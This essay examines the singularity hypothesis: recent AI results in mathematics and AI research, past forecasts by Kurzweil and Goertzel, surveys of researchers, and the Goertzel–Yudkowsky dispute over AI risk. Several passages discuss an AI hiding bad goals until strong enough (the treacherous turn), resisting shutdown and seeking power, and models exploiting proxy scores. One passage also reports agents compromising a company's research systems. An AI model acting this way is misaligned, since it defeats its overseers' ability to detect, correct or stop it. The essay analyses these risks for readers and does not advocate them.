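Mathematics gives much more public evidence of what AI can do in research. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished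 work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to prove a version with no outside force.

In October, AI systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

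These results are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. The 3-SAT algorithm is especially relevant to the singularity hypothesis because inventing algorithms is a large part of AI research.

But mathematics has an advantage over most research, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Thousands of agents can therefore try ideas, most of them wrong, and discard the failures without waiting for human reviewers or laboratory results. In terms of the research team above, AI has sped up both writing and review, and no one has to test anything on a separate cluster of chips. People had also chosen the problems and stated them precisely long before the agents began.

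Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

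*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, and the models might have done better with another. Still, the result suggests that finding a new method can remain hard for AI even when a computer can measure how well the method works.

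### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

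The gap they describe fits the companies' records. AI writes most of the code at all three companies, but people still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Huxiu points out that using a substitute score for open-ended work is also risky, because models may learn to exploit the score.

AI is still improving at open-ended work despite the growing gap. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic also argues that AI rarely advances through great new ideas, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal even if its judgement remained worse than a good researcher's.

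Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's point about institutions is more persuasive for society than for a laboratory. A hospital or a court may take years to change how it works, but an AI company can give its agents new tasks within days and needs no outside customer to adopt the results. Its own decisions can still slow it down. In July, after agents compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. When it restricted its Astra models further in August, the computing power going to them fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

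## Predicted dates: trend lines, expert surveys and past forecasts

AI companies' records show how much research AI does now, but not when an intelligence explosion might happen. The best-known dates come from Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Goertzel also expects human-level AI around 2029. Other recent forecasts range from 2027 to 2050 and later, while some people say AGI is already here. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AGI.

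### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil started from the price of computing. It had been falling faster and faster for about a century, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He assumed the fall would continue and worked forward from it:

1. The human brain does about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) calculations a second and has about 10¹³ bits of memory.
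2. A supercomputer would match that by 2010, and a computer costing $1,000 would match it around 2020.
3. Better scanners would let researchers build a working model of the brain by the mid-2020s. By 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as ten billion human brains. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Kurzweil therefore dated the singularity to 2045.

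With this method, errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on the predicted date. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by only about three years. Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's brain might take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, a thousand times his basic figure, which would add only ten years. Errors about software can matter much more, because the price curve gives dates only for hardware. Kurzweil relied on his own judgement about brain research when he put nine years between a $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power and a human-level mind.

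Kurzweil expected a gap between 2029 and the singularity. He called the years after 2029 "an era of consolidation" in which machines would make rapid gains, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). So the 2045 date comes from an amount of computing power rather than from Good's feedback loop. Goertzel told Shapira that he had accepted 2029 but thought Kurzweil underestimated how fast progress would be afterwards.

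### McDermott, Allen and Modis

McDermott criticized the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). In a summary of Goertzel's paper, Proulx (2007) lists three of McDermott's objections: that Kurzweil gave no proof that a singularity was coming, that scanning a brain into a computer would still not explain how intelligence works, and that it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

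In his paper, Goertzel defended the hypothesis more than the dates. He thought Kurzweil was too confident and should have given confidence intervals. Because long-range prediction about AGI is so hard, he preferred to set out a range of scenarios, including steady progress, a dead end and several kinds of singularity. He also proposed a route to AGI in which AI systems could control characters in online virtual worlds, such as talking parrots in Second Life, and learn language from thousands of human players. This route didn't need brain scans.

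Goertzel was right that there might be a route to AGI that doesn't work from the brain. Today's language models learned from text written by huge numbers of people, and their makers still only partly understand them. McDermott was probably right about brain scans, but that has turned out not to matter much. His complaint about the missing proof still applies.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves focused on software. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows research on the mind, because the more scientists learn about something like the brain, the more specialised theories they need. In their view, faster computers don't remove this brake, and breakthroughs don't arrive on a schedule.

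Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and didn't appear to have read the book. His better reply was that software improves quickly too. Between 1988 and 2003, one standard production-planning problem became about 43 million times faster to solve, with better computers contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. That is a single problem, but AI software has also become more efficient every year. Allen and Greaves still had a point about timing, because we can't tell from past efficiency gains when someone will have a missing idea.

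The physicist Theodore Modis argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how close the quantity is to its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is still 99% of its initial value, and at 10% it is still 90%, so the ceiling is very hard to detect from early data alone. Modis thought that by the time growth seemed about to explode, the quantity could increase only another 100-fold before reaching its ceiling.

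Kurzweil replied that each technology follows its own S-curve and a new one takes over as the old one levels off. Modis gave American oil production as an example of growth that had levelled off, but it has since come to support Kurzweil's point fairly well. Production peaked in 1970 and then declined, but it passed the old peak in 2018 after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. However, that took 48 years, and although a new technology may well arrive, the accuracy of a dated forecast also depends on when it does.

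### Kurzweil's curve and the chips people actually bought

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2011, a year later than he forecast. His forecast of what $1,000 would buy was much further off. In 2020 NVIDIA's RTX 3080 graphics card cost $699 and did about 3 × 10¹³ calculations a second at ordinary precision, so $1,000 bought less than 1% of the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a brain. Even the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use didn't close the gap.

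Goertzel doesn't mention this miss when he praises Kurzweil. He told Shapira that Kurzweil had expected a desktop or server computer to match the brain by 2029, with software catching up. IFLScience reported that he gave the same hardware date, 2029 or 2030, in a 2024 talk. But in the book, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that level around 2020. The hardware date has slipped by about a decade while the date for human-level AI has stayed the same, so the AI date can't depend very closely on the hardware date.

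Heavy spending has made up for the shortfall. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. Kurzweil's forecast happens to require the same pace, with $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020 and 10²⁶ in 2045. But his figure is for a fixed sum, whereas Epoch AI counts all the chips sold, whatever they cost.

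That difference matters over decades. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. For total computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow nearly 1.8-fold a year, or about 300-fold in ten years. Buyers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so by then they would need something like the whole output of the world economy. This growth could easily last until 2029, but it can't last until 2045 unless chips get cheaper much faster.

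Epoch AI's figures also show growth slowing, from roughly sixfold in 2023, whereas Kurzweil expected growth rates to rise. Capacity for running AI agents is growing faster, by an estimated factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow too.

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the date correctly in 2005, which would be impressive. But it will have come from companies spending billions to train models on text, not from the cheap computers and brain scans he expected, so it would be weak evidence for his prediction of a singularity in 2045. His other predictions also give little reason to trust his exact dates. In 2009 he said technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that this doesn't seem to have worked. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The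 Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates.

### Goertzel's own dates

Goertzel used to think Kurzweil's date was too late. In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, then gave three estimates. Imitating the brain would take until around 2040. With a concerted funding effort, computer scientists could quite possibly build a powerful AGI by 2020. His own system, Novamente, might do it in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". At the time, Novamente controlled a figure in a simulated world and was learning to play fetch. The team had written perhaps 40% of the system and had three people working on it full-time.

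Around the same time, Goertzel gave several talks called "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He reused the phrase for a 2014 book, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, which collects essays he wrote between 2008 and 2011, according to his *Happy Newtonmas fellow humans…*. But he was far more cautious when he only extended existing trends, writing in the abstract for *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* that curves of technological progress pointed to a singularity around 2040 to 2060. In 2020 he said that AGI had reached a "turning point" and that money and infrastructure were the only real obstacles, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020).

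In 2024, Goertzel stopped making his predicted date depend on funding. He told a conference that March that human-level AGI was plausible in three to eight years, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. Later that year, he narrowed the range to three to five years in a TechRadar interview, *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*.

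| When | Prediction | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | AGI around 2012 | enough funding for Novamente, and no setbacks | Goertzel |
| 2007 | AGI by 2020 | a concerted funding effort | Goertzel |
| 2007 | AGI around 2040 | only if people have to imitate the brain | Goertzel |
| about 2007 | AGI in ten years, so around 2017 | "if we really, really try" | Shapira |
| 2011 | singularity around 2040 to 2060 | trends continue | Goertzel |
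| 2014 | singularity in ten years, so around 2024 | "if we really really try" | Goertzel |
| March 2024 | AGI between 2027 and 2032, most likely 2029 or 2030 | none | Live Science |
| late 2024 | AGI between 2027 and 2029 | none | TechRadar |
| June 2026 | AGI around 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | none | Shapira |

The early dates that have passed weren't successes, but they weren't straightforward misses either, because the money didn't come. Goertzel told Shapira that humanity "certainly didn't" try hard enough until ChatGPT showed investors and governments what was possible. Shapira accepted this, but asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. Goertzel answered that the curves already included normal investor behaviour, since people invest little until a technology has proved itself and then invest a lot.

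The condition now looks nearly met, so a rough test is possible. If AGI takes ten years of serious effort, and the effort began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, AGI is due around the end of 2032, the late end of Goertzel's present range. If 2032 passes without AGI, though, he could say that people tried hard at the wrong thing, because most of the money goes into language models. He regards these as a useful component of an AGI but not its centre, partly because they can't keep learning once their training ends.

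Goertzel gave three reasons for his 2024 forecast: Kurzweil's models, the progress of language models, and his own work on a system called OpenCog Hyperon. But Kurzweil's forecast was the one he was agreeing with, and outsiders had little way to check his work on Hyperon. The science blogger at The NESS (2024) had hoped that an expert might know of unpublished research, but still found the forecast far too optimistic.

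Goertzel's predicted date for AGI has barely moved since early 2024, so the wait has shrunk from five or six years to about three. A common joke about AI therefore fits his record less well than it fits the field's. In Shermer's version, from *In the Year 9595*, the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". This is partly true of the field as a whole. *How We’re Predicting AI* examined 95 dated predictions and found that they tended to put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever people made them. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failures.

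A similarly short forecast has failed before. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, the same range Goertzel gave in 2024. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models predict better than experts' unaided judgement. This is a reason to take Kurzweil's curves more seriously than Goertzel's early guesses, even though the curves were partly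 wrong.

### What surveys asked researchers

In one of the first surveys of AGI researchers, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference when AI would reach milestones such as passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science and becoming superhuman, and what difference massive funding would make. They published the answers in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Most respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, but they disagreed strongly about the dates and even the order of the milestones. Goertzel's ten-year forecasts assumed that massive funding would help a great deal. The respondents doubted this, especially if the money went to only a few approaches, even though people who attend an AGI conference are more likely than other researchers to think AGI is near.

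*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger survey that asked directly about an intelligence explosion. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Most who answered it gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. The argument assumes that AI has already taken over research, so their answers don't predict when an intelligence explosion would happen.

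The forecasts in the same survey depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task without help by 2047, but the date was 2116 when they were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. These forecasts are at best a rough guide, since they change so much with the wording or the news.

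Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76% of the 475 AI researchers in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't rule out early dates, since companies can also change their approach, though people often quote it as evidence against them. Goertzel agrees with the 76% and still expects AGI around 2029.

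Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers at length for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* instead of asking for dates. They invited 182 people and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025, including seven from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities. When the term "intelligence explosion" came up, the interviewers defined it as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people.

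Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

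The two groups explained their disagreement differently. Company researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be wrong. Sceptics said that AI companies have investors to impress, and one PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Field and colleagues can't settle which group is right. They didn't choose their 25 interviewees at random. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and anyone with no interest in the subject had little reason to agree to an interview. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

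One interviewee suggested putting the prediction "on a calendar" by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete. They thought reaching 40-hour tasks might take another five doublings, which would mean the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or the spring of 2027 if each takes four. The method resembles Kurzweil's, but it measures what AI can do instead of what computers cost. As with Kurzweil's method, the last step is difficult, because an AI that can finish a 40-hour task may still be unable to choose a good one.

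### How recent forecasts have done

Surveys from 2023 or even 2025 are already out of date, because AI has since progressed faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

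This is a good reason not to dismiss early dates as hype. It is less useful for choosing between 2029 and 2040, because a forecaster who correctly predicts next year's test scores can still misjudge how many obstacles remain after that. Minsky's generation also saw rapid progress before it slowed.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is evidence about reasoning ability, but proofs are unusually easy to check, so it gives much weaker support to a forecast about every field.

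Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the computer-chess estimate, was more cautious two weeks later in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The two men disagree less than those dates suggest, because full automation requires more than matching experts, and a chance of about 20% of such an event within about two years is high. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare could draw much the same conclusion from either forecast.

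### Whether AGI has already arrived

The widest disagreements come from what forecasters mean by "AGI". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared three forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 2028 for an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company. A panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050. The panel's definition requires AGI to surpass the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

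Benaich deserves credit for grading his own forecasts each year. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee points out that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" fairly without a definition of AGI. The panel's forecast is much easier to grade, though the panel includes the kinds of forecasters who, according to Todd's figures, have recently underestimated the speed of progress.

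Huang's and Brockman's announcements in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra had the same problem. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips, with 400,000 more on the way, so Huang had an obvious interest.

The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on a computer-use test and 57.9% on a test of command-line tasks. Nobody had tested it directly on other proposed measures of general intelligence. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI said it had used a more capable internal model to produce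 its proposed Navier–Stokes proof, then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Goertzel, who chairs the society, had forecast AGI for around 2029, so he too had some stake in the answer, but the society's review relies on publicly available results.

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends largely on the test. Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 was the Turing test, and by one standard a machine passed it four years early. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute conversations with both GPT-4.5 and a real person, and took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A longer conversation with expert judges would be much harder to pass. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which takes a capable robot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list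 of ten varied tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult across the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with a particular weakness in storing new long-term memories. Goertzel similarly complains that language models can't keep learning. But Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because "general" covers too much.

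Many of these tests are irrelevant to the singularity hypothesis. An AI that can't make coffee could still set off an intelligence explosion if it could do an AI researcher's whole job, and one that talks exactly like a person might be useless in a laboratory. Kokotajlo's forecast is more relevant to Good's argument because it concerns a kind of work that goes into building the next AI. But it covers only coding, and although AI already does most of the coding at the leading companies, it has not taken over the choice of what to build.

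## Why Goertzel wants superintelligence sooner and Yudkowsky wants it stopped

Goertzel and Yudkowsky both expect an AGI to make itself far more intelligent than any human, and both think it could kill everyone. Yudkowsky concludes that the world should stop trying to build one, while Goertzel concludes that it should hurry to build a good one.

Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence sooner too. His early online essay *Staring into the Singularity* gave 2021 as the date of the Singularity and added "personally, I'd like to do it sooner". In 2000 he visited Goertzel's company Webmind to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025) that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was designing to build an AGI himself. Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky hoped to solve the safety problem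 before anyone else built a dangerous machine. In his view, Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as he saw how hard it was to work out what "friendly to humans" means and how to make a machine stay friendly while it rewrote itself.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's case starts from the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* makes a similar case, calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, having more of it doesn't determine what the goals are. A superintelligence could, for example, use all its skill to make paperclips.

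Few goals a machine might have would leave room for humans, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Machines with very different aims could therefore all have reason to take what people need and to stop anyone from switching them off. Human values are also so complicated that a short instruction leaves most of them out. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes in their brains. A machine could do this kind of harm without hating anyone, just as builders can kill the ants on a construction site without hating them.

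An intelligence explosion makes such a mistake permanent. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they would have no time to correct a machine that became superintelligent within days. Tests beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a weak AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to do as it liked. Bostrom calls this change in behavior a *treacherous turn*. If reaching superintelligence took fifty years instead, people would have many more chances to notice and fix errors.

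### The "Scary Idea" and the missing argument

Goertzel replied at length in an October 2010 blog post, which IEET also published. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the Singularity Institute's view that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for this view, so he reconstructed one from four premises.

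| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are fragile, so a roughly human-like AGI would soon lose them | Doubtful, because human values have changed repeatedly and seem fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has clearly matched a highly intelligent human |
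| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AGI is provably friendly | Nobody knows, and experiments with early AGIs should help to find out |

Goertzel mainly objected that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show it is likely. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because physicists keep revising the laws such a proof would rely on and nobody can define "safe" precisely enough. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they behave. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build a machine to guard them.

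Goertzel was right that the Singularity Institute had not justified its near-certainty. But a disaster that would kill everyone doesn't have to be likely to justify caution, and if nobody can prove an AGI safe, that is a reason to worry as well as a reason to stop asking for proofs. His plan also assumes that researchers could learn from early AGIs how later ones will behave. They can't learn from a toddler-level AGI what a machine will do once it no longer needs its makers, and Goertzel now expects only six to twelve months between human-level AGI and a significantly superhuman one.

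Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, discussed the post with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel described a class in which Anna Salamon, who worked with the institute, had said that an AGI not based on a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged her, she first argued from what randomly chosen minds would be like, then said that even a small risk justified great care. Goertzel thought this retreat was dishonest. The second claim was certainly much weaker, but it could still be enough to justify going slowly. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him, and promised to work on one. Goertzel said he would stop his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

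### Stupid goals and open-ended intelligence

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also discussed a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards and that the machine would probably keep it. The machine would judge any new goal by the one it already had, and a new goal would lead to fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

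Goertzel then argued, more convincingly, that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind probably has to rely partly on other processes, which might make it drift from its original aims. He admitted this was an intuition, but pointed out that Muehlhauser couldn't prove a superintelligent Mickey Mouse machine was possible. If Goertzel is right, single-minded machines are less likely than Yudkowsky fears. But a machine that stops pursuing Mickey Mouse could still drift towards something else that leaves no room for people.

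By 2015 Bostrom's book had supplied much of the missing argument, and Goertzel accepted more of it than his tone suggests. He broke the case into six steps and tended to agree with the first four, including the claim that a freely self-modifying AGI would probably lose the friendly goals its makers gave it. He partly agreed with the fifth, that it would end up with goals that had little to do with human values. He mostly rejected only the last step, that this would probably kill everyone, arguing that such a machine might go elsewhere and leave humans alone. He added that humans can no more estimate the odds of this than ants can predict what people will do to their colony. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt both Yudkowsky's confidence and any assurance that humans would be safe.

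Goertzel's deeper objection was that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrongly picture an intelligent machine as one that maximises a fixed reward. He preferred the theory of *open-ended intelligence*, developed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which intelligence grows as many interacting parts learn to coordinate with one another and with their surroundings. The system's goals come and go, as a person's do. Goertzel later described such a system as driven both to preserve itself and to grow beyond what it was. On this view, the smile machine shows the danger of one crude way of building AI, and a machine that learned human values by living among people would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

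Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further than his former co-author and called such scenarios logically incoherent, at least for machines programmed to be friendly. But a machine can understand what people meant and still not care. Open-ended intelligence doesn't remove this danger, because a system that outgrows its old goals could also outgrow its concern for people. Humans fit the theory of open-ended intelligence well, and they have driven many other species to extinction without any fixed goal of doing so.

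Goertzel also rejected AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that most AIs would seek power and protect their goals. He thought Omohundro's argument worked only if separate AIs competed for resources. Even then, he wrote, the winners might be systems that cared only about creating the most powerful successors and not about preserving themselves. This is a reasonable objection to Omohundro, but an AI that cares only about making more powerful AIs sounds no safer for humans. The argument about keeping goals also doesn't depend on competition, since the Mickey Mouse machine would have the same reason to keep its goal if it were alone.

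### Minds that people raise

In his 2025 reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel again argued that nobody will pick an AGI at random from all possible minds. People will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a good answer to Salamon's argument, but it doesn't answer the treacherous turn. Builders can select only for the behaviour they see, and a mind that cares about people could behave identically in training to one that is pretending to care. The builders' aims also matter, and Goertzel himself complains that most of them want profit or military advantage.

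Goertzel next argued that values and intelligence tend to develop together. He pointed out that mammals are more intelligent and emotionally warmer than reptiles, and that humans have the broadest compassion of all. But mammals also look after their young, which could explain their warmth, rather than intelligence. His other example was that training can influence how language models behave, which he took as a sign that they can learn values. It is just as much a sign that values and intelligence are separate, because if training can make a model kinder, different training could presumably make an equally capable model crueller.

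Goertzel also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader pointed out in the comments that the book makes a narrower claim, about superintelligence built with methods like today's. This brings the two sides closer, because Goertzel also distrusts today's methods and is building Hyperon partly to make a machine more capable of moral reflection.

### One careful project or many open ones

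Yudkowsky and Bostrom have suggested that a small, carefully chosen group might be the safest builders of AGI. Bostrom imagined governments isolating the scientists from the rest of the world. Goertzel quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called this "the highway to tyranny" because whoever had guns and money would control that group. Goertzel prefers open-source development, in which anyone can inspect and improve the code. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) conceded that no method is likely to guarantee that an AGI will be friendly, but argued that people can make friendliness more likely.

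Goertzel admits that someone with bad intentions could copy open code and build killer robots. In 2015 he called it "open to debate" whether several AGIs would prevent disasters better than one, but guessed that they would. By 2025 he was calling decentralised development "technically safer", mainly because he thought a system with many contributors is less likely to have narrow goals and open-source software is often safer than closed software.

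Open-source programmers often fix a bug only after it has done some harm, so the comparison with software fails if there is no second try. With an intelligence explosion, more projects also mean more chances of a fatal mistake. If each of 100 projects independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that nobody could contain, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 63%. Goertzel's position is stronger if other AIs could contain a dangerous one. That depends on whether one system could get far ahead of the rest, which Yudkowsky debated with Hanson. Goertzel's position is also stronger when the danger is tyranny, because the worst case may then be a single project in the wrong hands.

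### Goertzel's June 2026 admission

In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but agreed that its weakest form is probably true: an extremely intelligent mind with terrible values could exist in principle. He thought a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but said he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't "quite managed to yet".

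He had convinced himself of a narrower claim, that an AGI that is already compassionate and has the right design will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. His mathematical argument for this uses fixed points, which are values that a process leaves unchanged. For example, 1 is a fixed point of squaring, because 1 squared is 1.

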